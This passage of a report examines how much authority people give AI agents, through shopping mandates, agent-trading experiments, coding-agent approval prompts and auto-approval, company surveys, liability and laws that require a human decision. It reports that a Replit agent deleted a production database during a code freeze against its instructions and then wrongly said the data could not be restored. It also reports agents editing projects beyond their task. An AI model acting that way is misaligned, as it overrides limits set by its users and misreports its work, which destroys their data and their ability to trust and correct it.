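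| Step | Traveller present | Traveller absent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Asks the agent to find a bag | Signs an intent mandate: a black cabin bag, up to $120, by Friday |
| Offer | The shop signs a basket with one bag at $110 | The shop does the same on Thursday, after a price cut |
| Approval | Checks the basket and signs it on their phone | The agent checks the basket against the mandate |
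| Payment | The bank learns that an agent took part and the buyer was present | The bank learns that an agent took part and the buyer was absent |

When the traveller is present, the agent only prepares a purchase for the traveller to approve, so it has no authority to act in the sense used here. It does have that authority, within the limits of the mandate, when the traveller is absent. Even then, the shop can ask the traveller to come back and confirm if the instruction isn't specific enough, and the bank can decline the payment or ask for another check.

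The signatures are most useful in a dispute. If the agent paid $140, the intent mandate shows that it exceeded its permission. If the shop sent a brown bag, the signed basket shows what it had promised. But if the agent paid $119 for a black bag with a broken zip and terrible reviews, the signatures would all be valid. A mandate can prove that the buyer allowed a purchase, but not that the agent chose well. To guard against a bad choice, the traveller needs either a better agent or the right to return the bag.

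Writing the mandate also takes effort. The traveller could exclude bags with poor reviews, name acceptable brands and require free returns, but that might take as long as buying the bag themselves. Delegation saves the most work when the same instruction covers many purchases, which may be why recurring services ranked first among the categories in Accenture's survey.

### Whom the agent works for

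Some buyers may believe an agent is competent but doubt that it will act in their interest. The company behind it might earn a commission, favour its own products or sell a place on the shortlist. Wright and colleagues found that trust in recommendations mattered at every level of delegation, while perceived impartiality was a key requirement for fully autonomous buying.

Evidence also suggests that users worry more about control and privacy than about competence. In *The New AI Handshake*, PYMNTS Intelligence asked people who preferred AI to wait for a request why they felt that way. The most common reason, given by 74.1%, was wanting to control when AI gets involved, while 56.1% didn't want it monitoring their activity or data. Only 20% lacked confidence that it would get things right. Among Android users, 31% would not trust any company to supply an AI assistant, compared with 23% of iPhone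 users.

Yet people don't always trust an agent less when it has a greater conflict of interest. Wright and colleagues report that consumers are more than twice as likely to trust an agent from a brand or retailer as one from an AI company, even though a retailer's agent has an obvious reason to recommend what the retailer sells. The respondents' main reasons were that these companies already knew their preferences, had served them well and offered a large selection. They may also find a shop's motives easier to guess than an AI company's.

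An approval step gives little protection against this kind of bias, because the provider has already influenced the purchase through its advice. If an agent hides a $200 flight and recommends one for $220, the traveller will see a reasonable price and tap "confirm". A suspicious buyer has almost as much reason to worry about the shortlist as about the payment, and comparing prices elsewhere would help more than a confirm button. A spending limit caps how much a buyer can lose to a biased agent, but the agent can still steer every purchase within that limit.

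### Agents that trade for their owners

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how each volunteer first told Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled for a week, and could not consult the volunteers before closing a deal.

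The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners exchanged the goods afterwards. The goods included a snowboard, a broken folding bike and 19 ping-pong balls. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were not typical consumers, since they worked for the company that makes Claude, traded with colleagues and received the money from their employer. But they gave agents full authority over real property, which nobody in the surveys had to do.

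Anthropic ran three other versions of the market with the same people and goods, but nobody carried out those deals. In two of them, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. Participants didn't know about the difference.

Haiku, the weaker agent, was worse at bargaining than Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. A broken bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was, to the same buyer. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals.

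Participants in the real market took part in an average of 5.4 deals each, at an average price of about $20, for a total of roughly $108 per person. A weaker agent would have cost its owner about $14, or 13% of that total, not counting missed deals. Nobody lost this money, because every agent in the real market ran on Opus.

Anthropic concludes that people represented by the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants ranked the results of all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. The sample is too small to settle whether people noticed, because 20 of the 28 would have had to share a preference for it to be statistically significant.

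Participants also rated deals by the two models as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, the losses of weak buyers and weak sellers would cancel out in these averages. Still, a right to approve the sale wouldn't have helped the bike's owner much, because the owner couldn't have told from a $38 offer that another agent could get $65.

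Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results. The model mattered more. Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues found a similar link between a model's size and its negotiating ability in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). In that study, AI buyers and sellers negotiated the prices of real consumer products, but no person owned the goods or stood to lose money.

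In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books to find each person one they would enjoy. When Anthropic re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

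To test how well the agents understood their owners, Anthropic had participants rank ten books and compared each ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is decent after a five-minute conversation, but the agent could still easily choose a book its owner doesn't want.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A stronger model can't fully make up for information its owner never gave it. In the earlier experiment, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, a mistake he could have prevented by briefly checking the purchase first.

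## Programmers who stop approving each step of a coding agent

Checking a single purchase takes little effort, but programmers who use AI coding agents may face hundreds of approval requests in a session, and many turn these requests off. Unlike surveys and one-off experiments, usage records from these tools show how much authority people give an AI as they get used to it.

### From suggested lines to running commands

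Early AI coding tools proposed the next few lines, and the programmer accepted them, changed them or kept typing. A coding agent instead starts from a goal, such as fixing a login error. It searches the project for the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,100 developers and other professionals used agents at work in April 2026, up from 31% in the programming site's 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's annual surveys aren't random samples, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see them.

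A coding agent may show a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. The programmer can allow or refuse the action, and some tools offer to allow similar actions for the rest of the session. Under auto-approve, which some programmers call "YOLO mode", the agent acts without showing these prompts.

Approval prompts can be hard to answer well because, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, they show commands but not what those commands will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The programmer would have to read the script to give an informed answer.

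Permission also doesn't guarantee that an action fits the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals.

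### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models. Some came from its coding agent, Claude Code, where researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. In the API data, researchers could see only single tool calls, which are individual actions such as reading a file or sending a message.

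Claude Code asks for approval by default. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Even experienced users therefore kept some manual approval in about half or more of their sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. If every turn carried the same independent risk, the more experienced users would interrupt at least once in about 31% of four-turn sessions, compared with about 19% for the less experienced group.

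Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, experienced users have moved from approving projects in advance to stopping the bad ones later. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

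Claude also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. Some of the limits on its autonomy therefore came from how Anthropic trained it and designed the product rather than from users' reluctance.

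The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns changed much more. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may have changed the mix, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

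On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged both from the context of each call, and a manual check found that it sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. It also acknowledges that customers may review an agent's work outside what the API records.

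People were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

The 0.8% figure is less reassuring for a long chain of actions than for a single one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would include at least one about 55% of the time (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably aren't spread evenly, because an agent that emails customers takes many such actions and one that edits code on a test machine takes few. An average over all calls doesn't show which agents can do lasting damage.

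### How large is the deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It points out that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually making use of abilities existing models already had. As further evidence, it notes that among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

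The study also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes.

That comparison is weak evidence of unused autonomy. The five-hour figure measures how long a person would need, while the 42-minute figure measures how long the agent ran. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so there would be no unused autonomy to explain. Anthropic itself warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. A 50% success rate would also be a poor reason to stop supervising an agent, unless its failures did little harm and were easy to spot.

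A coding agent can run for a long time without doing difficult work. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research blog of the analytics company Jellyfish, describes a Claude Code run of over three hours in which the agent was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. It also describes an agent that only checked something every ten minutes.

The rise in auto-approval is also hard to interpret because only people who keep using the tool reach 750 sessions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 120 of the auto-approvers and 160 of the others are still active a few months later, the share who auto-approve will have risen from 20% to 43%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The users in Anthropic's chart had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users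 may have been unusually keen to delegate from the start.

The default setting also complicates the comparison, because a new user who approves every action may distrust the agent or may not have found the setting that turns off prompts. Later auto-approval could reflect knowing the settings as much as trusting Claude. If the product had auto-approved by default, the starting figure might have been far above 20% with the same users and model.

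The evidence from Anthropic's staff is also ambiguous, since people intervene less when a better model makes fewer mistakes. The staff may have given the model more freedom as it improved, leaving no more of its ability unused than before. All these records also come from one company, whose customers may differ from those of other AI developers.

It still seems likely that users give coding agents less autonomy than the agents could handle, because many who could switch off approvals leave them on even for simple work. But turn lengths and the share of sessions on auto-approve don't show how large this gap is. A better test would randomly assign comparable users to different default approval settings on isolated machines, then measure how much work they completed and how much damage they had to repair.

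### Keeping the goal and handing over the method

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured decisions instead of running time. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

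People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. Similarly, the traveller with the cancelled flight might insist on arriving before noon for under $300 but let the assistant choose the airline and the seat.

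Claude took about ten actions per user prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight per turn when users made over 80% of execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of planning decisions.

Each prompt set off about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. In the forecasting experiment, by contrast, national security professionals largely ignored advice. An expert programmer can state exactly what the agent should produce and quickly see whether the result is wrong, whereas a forecaster has to wait for events. However, the classifier's expertise ratings depended partly on how precisely people gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify. A user who asks for more checks will set off more actions, so some of the association may come from how the study defined expertise.

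*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports from OpenAI's usage data that people are giving larger tasks to Codex, the company's agent. Between January and June 2026, the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold, and the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone running three agents can hardly read every approval prompt, though the study doesn't report users' approval settings.

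Use also differed between groups. Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens (the small units of text that models process) that OpenAI's staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT. Among people with personal accounts who had used either product in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex. Johnston and colleagues argue that capability alone can't explain such differences, because adoption also depends on access to files, skills, management and ways of checking the work. This supports the idea that people leave available capabilities unused, but it doesn't show that they do so out of reluctance to give up control.

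Jellyfish's data from its client companies in spring 2026 resemble Anthropic's earlier figures. The median turn lasted one minute, and one in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes. Among the longest turns, 83% had little human involvement, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Part of this difference arises because Jellyfish measured involvement as a share of the turn's duration. A person who spends 30 seconds on an instruction is involved for half of a one-minute turn but only about 0.5% of a 94-minute one.

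Interruptions are also only a small part of how users supervise agents. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real coding sessions in which users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against their output in 45.7%, often with corrections or reports of failures.

### Learned trust and approval fatigue

People may stop approving each step because the agent has earned their trust, or because they are tired of clicking. The approval rate alone can't show which reason applies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, but someone who read every request carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless.

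If programmers stop approving each step because they have learned to trust the agent, they should still check the kinds of work they haven't seen it do well. A programmer who has watched an agent edit files correctly for weeks has a reason to stop checking its edits, but has learned little about how well it handles a customer database. Fatigue should make programmers less attentive to all requests, including dangerous ones, especially late in a session with many prompts.

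Salerno and colleagues found signs of both. They followed their interviews with a survey, in which 107 practitioners answered the questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default.
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.
- 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.
- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights.

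The last two results suggest that many programmers keep firm limits even when they have stopped reading routine prompts. But interviewees also said they approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. One complained that without blanket permission, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another recalled a three-hour deadline that left no time to read anything.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason to think people are selective. In its survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands, without close review. The share of developers who did so was highest, at 36%, for using the internet and connected services. People do seem to distinguish between risks, but even for reading secrets and other sensitive files, where the share was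 lowest, 21% often approved requests without close review.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code weren't reliably more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Code stays on the screen for inspection, but a programmer has to judge an action before it happens, often in the middle of other work. Some actions, such as reading a password, leave no trace in the code.

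Knowing about accidents wasn't associated with closer review either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first, so it doesn't establish that news of accidents makes people careless. Developers who watch the agent continuously may also feel less need to study each prompt.

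How much autonomy people granted depended more on the person than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so developers' general attitude to agents explains only part of their ratings. The students Dizon and colleagues studied also differed widely in how much they used a website's assistant.

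The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but it can't show that they supervise as closely as before. If a user sees five prompts per turn and refuses one in 20, they refuse at least one prompt in about 23% of turns (1 − 0.95⁵), even if they never interrupt. If the same user then switches to auto-approve and interrupts 9% of turns, they intervene much less often than before. A fair measure would count refusals and interruptions together and record how many dangerous actions each method stopped.

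Fatigue can have serious consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reviewed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that auto-approval had played a part in 80 of them. In 31, the approval prompts had given users too little information. Keeping the prompts on therefore doesn't guarantee safety if people can't tell what they are approving. The reports don't establish how risky auto-approval is, since nobody knows how many sessions with and without it ended safely.

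### What developers say they trust

The largest recent survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), suggests that most developers trust AI only under certain conditions. It received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered the question about trust in the output of AI tools and agents.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
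| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow describes the rise in trust in AI from 31% to 87% in a year as huge, but the two figures aren't comparable because the answer options changed. The 87% counts every answer that expresses any trust, including those from people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks, so it is as broad a total as the 61% in Visa's shopping survey.

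The most popular answer is about checking the agent's work, and it could support either keeping or giving up approvals. A developer who can verify the finished code in a minute has little reason to approve each step. One who can't may want to watch every step, or may not use the agent for that task.

Developers also use AI mainly where they can judge its work. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on.

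In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems. These results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that experienced users use auto-approval in over 40% of their Claude Code sessions. The survey figures are shares of people, while Anthropic's is a share of sessions, so heavy users have more influence on it.

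Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. Of the 175 developers who gave usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability. But 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits on what it could do, and 19% wanted ways to contain or undo mistakes. One respondent would be generous with autonomy as long as the agent couldn't easily cause "a large, silent failure".

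### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was using the agent to build an application. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that this happened during a code freeze meant to prevent such damage. The agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

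The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version was impossible, but he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable data.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, but it still had access to the live database. The instruction worked only if the agent followed it, whereas removing access would have prevented the deletion even if the agent misread its instructions. Replit's changes mostly addressed this weakness. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its system for restoring earlier versions and worked on a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes without risk to their live code. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable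 and offered a refund.

California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Lemkin wrote he would never trust Replit again. But the share of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey who had used Replit was 22 percentage points higher in April 2026 than in 2025.

The increase doesn't show that the accident had no effect, because the two surveys reached different people and demand for such tools was growing quickly. Most of the new users had read about the accident at most, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments saw the model's errors for themselves. Replit's new safeguards may also have reassured some customers, but the usage figures don't separate their effect from that of better models or cheaper software.

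### Why programming moved first

A programmer can often find out within minutes whether an agent's work is good. Many projects have automated tests, which run the program on known cases and report wrong results. The agent can run these tests, correct its mistakes and rerun them before anyone looks at the code. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could make trust grow more slowly in those fields.

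Programmers also had a way to undo mistakes long before agents existed. Version control software such as Git saves successive versions of a project and shows which lines changed between them. If an agent ruins ten files, the programmer can restore the last saved version with a command or two. The agent can also work on a separate copy, called a branch, which leaves the main version untouched until someone merges the changes.

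The earlier formula for the value of a veto shows how much the cost of a mistake matters. Suppose an agent makes the right edit 98% of the time, undoing a wrong one takes five minutes, and the programmer's time costs $60 an hour. If a ten-second review catches 80% of errors, it costs about $0.17 and saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $5, or $0.08, so approving each edit wastes time. If the agent could delete a database worth $20,000 with the same error rate, a review would save $320 on average. It therefore makes sense to auto-approve edits but still require permission for deletions.

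With auto-approve, a coding agent can change files and run commands without asking, but a person can usually still decide whether the finished code becomes part of the product. The programmer has moved the veto from each step to the result. That is too late for a traveller whose non-refundable ticket has been bought or a patient who has swallowed a tablet. Handing over the intermediate steps is much easier when they have few consequences of their own.

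This protection has gaps. Tests find only the errors somebody thought to test for, and restoring a file doesn't retrieve a password the agent has sent to an outside service. The final review can also become a formality. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and half admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, so most had no record to consult if the agent caused damage outside the code.

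## Companies, liability and laws that require a human decision

A programmer working alone can switch off an agent's approval prompts, but in a company the employer usually decides how much authority an agent has, within limits set by contracts, insurers and the law. Employees still influence the result, because employers need them to operate the agents and check what the agents do.

### What workers want and what experts think necessary

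Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, collected ratings from 1,500 American workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations, all of them tasks that people can do on a computer. A panel of 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. Both groups used a five-level scale of human involvement:

- H1: the agent does the whole task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
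- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent can't finish the task without human input.
- H5: the agent can't function unless a person is involved throughout.

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts put 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, mostly at H1, the level at which AI does the task without human involvement.

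The 47.5% comes from a question about how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a worker may have answered "considerable" out of doubt that the agent could manage alone rather than reluctance to give up control. The experts also agreed with each other only moderately (0.511 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), so some of the mismatches are probably noise. The ratings date from the first half of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so experts would probably place more tasks at H1 today.

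Workers also rated how much of each task they would hand to a fully capable AI. This question is much like the one Wheeler and colleagues asked, and is a closer measure of what workers want. The average was above the midpoint of the five-point scale for 46.1% of tasks. Few tasks drew strong feelings, with 7.1% averaging at least 4 and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks.

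Workers' desire to automate a task correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of whether AI could do it (0.17). Workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (−0.28) and tasks where they feared losing their jobs (−0.22). The traveller with the cancelled flight has no such fear, because an assistant that books the seat only relieves them of a chore.

### What companies let agents do

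Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. We therefore can't use the interviews to estimate what share of companies let agents act alone, but they show some of the obstacles inside a company that wants to let agents do so.

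Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes a company that introduced an AI tool for approving documents. Managers hoped to double the output of the human reviewers and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%, but they found it hard to persuade staff to take on twice the work. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. At those rates, the faster reviewers would finish 210 documents in a seven-hour day and the slower ones fewer than 42.

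Staff who review the tool's proposals slowly may be protecting themselves from a heavier workload, or they may be the only ones still reading the documents. Managers have considered offering gift cards for faster reviews. If the reward depends only on speed, it will encourage staff to approve whatever the tool proposes, and the company will have handed the decision to the tool without choosing to.

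Companies also need experts to write an agent's instructions and judge its output, and those experts may not want to help. One employee told the interviewers that cooperating would be like building their own coffin. A law firm keeps people involved for a different reason. AI can write first drafts of some of its legal documents, but junior lawyers who never draft anything may not learn to recognise a bad draft, so the firm now has junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together. Even if the AI were perfectly accurate, the firm would still need to train junior lawyers at first, because it will need experienced lawyers for its other work.

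The best available figures come from a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). In August 2026, VentureBeat asked 140 respondents whether their organisations let agents change live systems after automated tests, without human review.

| Position on unreviewed changes | Share of respondents |
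|---|---|
| Already allow some, for low-risk agents | 27% |
| Building towards it within 12 months | 20% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 35% |
| Deploy no autonomous agents | 16% |
| Unsure | 2% |

According to VentureBeat, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already let them make some such changes without a human veto, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes. Its headline figure, that 56% trust their agents in this way, also includes the 24% that only plan to allow it.

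The same figure was 75% in July, and the share of organisations with agents that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42% in one month. Companies rarely change policy that fast. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members in the two months, and reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also jumped, from 31% to 59%, so both jumps could come from differences between the groups. Plumb notes that the decline also appears among people with the final say over AI purchases (88% to 61%), but they selected themselves too. If companies had really turned back to human review, more of them should have expected their spending on it to grow fastest, but that share went from 31% to 30%.

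Companies have a practical reason for caution. Of the respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% reported at least one case in the previous year where an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. The figure doesn't show how often failures happen, since a company with a thousand successful releases and one failure would count towards the 61%.

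Surveys from companies that sell agents, or earn money from those that do, deserve less weight. According to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage workflows. Anthropic benefits if other companies think they are falling behind. The figure also measures use rather than authority, since a person could be approving every stage of those workflows.

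*Bounded Autonomy*, from the business software marketplace G2, is more cautious. Risk and liability were the main limit on autonomy for 54% of organisations, and sensitive work required human approval in 77% of cases. These results fit VentureBeat's better, but software sellers can also profit from caution by offering approval tools.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, often including full delegation of a task. This figure, too, measures labour more than authority, although it seems to show companies letting AI act on its own. A company that has Claude sort 10,000 customer complaints may still have a person decide every refund.

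### Who answers for an agent's mistake

A company that gives a task to software can't transfer liability for mistakes to the software. The clearest example so far involves an airline chatbot that was only authorized to answer questions.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

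In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt CA$650.88 in damages, or CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

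The Moffatt decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also relied on contract terms without producing them, so a company with clear terms and better evidence might do better.

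Even so, the case shows that limiting an AI to advice doesn't free a company from liability. Moffatt made the decision and bought the tickets, and the airline still had to pay. But bad advice costs the company money only if a customer relies on it and complains, whereas an agent that issues refunds can lose money as soon as it makes a mistake.

Software can also repeat a mistake far more often than one employee could. If 500 customers had received the same wrong answer and won the same damages, Air Canada would have owed about CA$325,000. The earlier formula for the value of a veto implies that a 50-cent review catching 80% of errors pays for itself if at least one answer in about 1,040 leads to a loss of CA$650.88. Most misled customers never bring a claim, so a company that counts only its own costs will review less than its customers would like.

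Contract law gives a company few ways out of a deal its agent makes. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. A company whose purchasing agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100 therefore can't cancel just because no employee saw the order.

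The company might try to recover its loss from the agent's supplier, but software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the cap is $20,000 and a mistake costs $200,000, the company has to cover the remaining $180,000. Some suppliers accept more liability. For example, the manufacturer of the autonomous eye-screening device accepted liability for the device's diagnoses.

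Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering specialised cover for AI errors in 2025. A company with such an exclusion and no specialised policy has good reason to require a human signature, even on work the AI agent does well. An employee's approval may not reduce errors much, but it could make a loss easier to present as an ordinary human mistake. An insurer might still dispute that if the employee approved the work without reviewing it.

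### Decisions the law reserves for a person

Some laws give people a right to human involvement, regardless of what the company, its insurer or the user prefers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) mentions two European examples, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 14 of the AI Act. California has a stricter rule for one kind of decision.

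| Rule | Where it applies | What a person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Usually, reconsider the decision if the individual asks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Understand, override and stop the system |
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' judgments of medical necessity | Make the decision |

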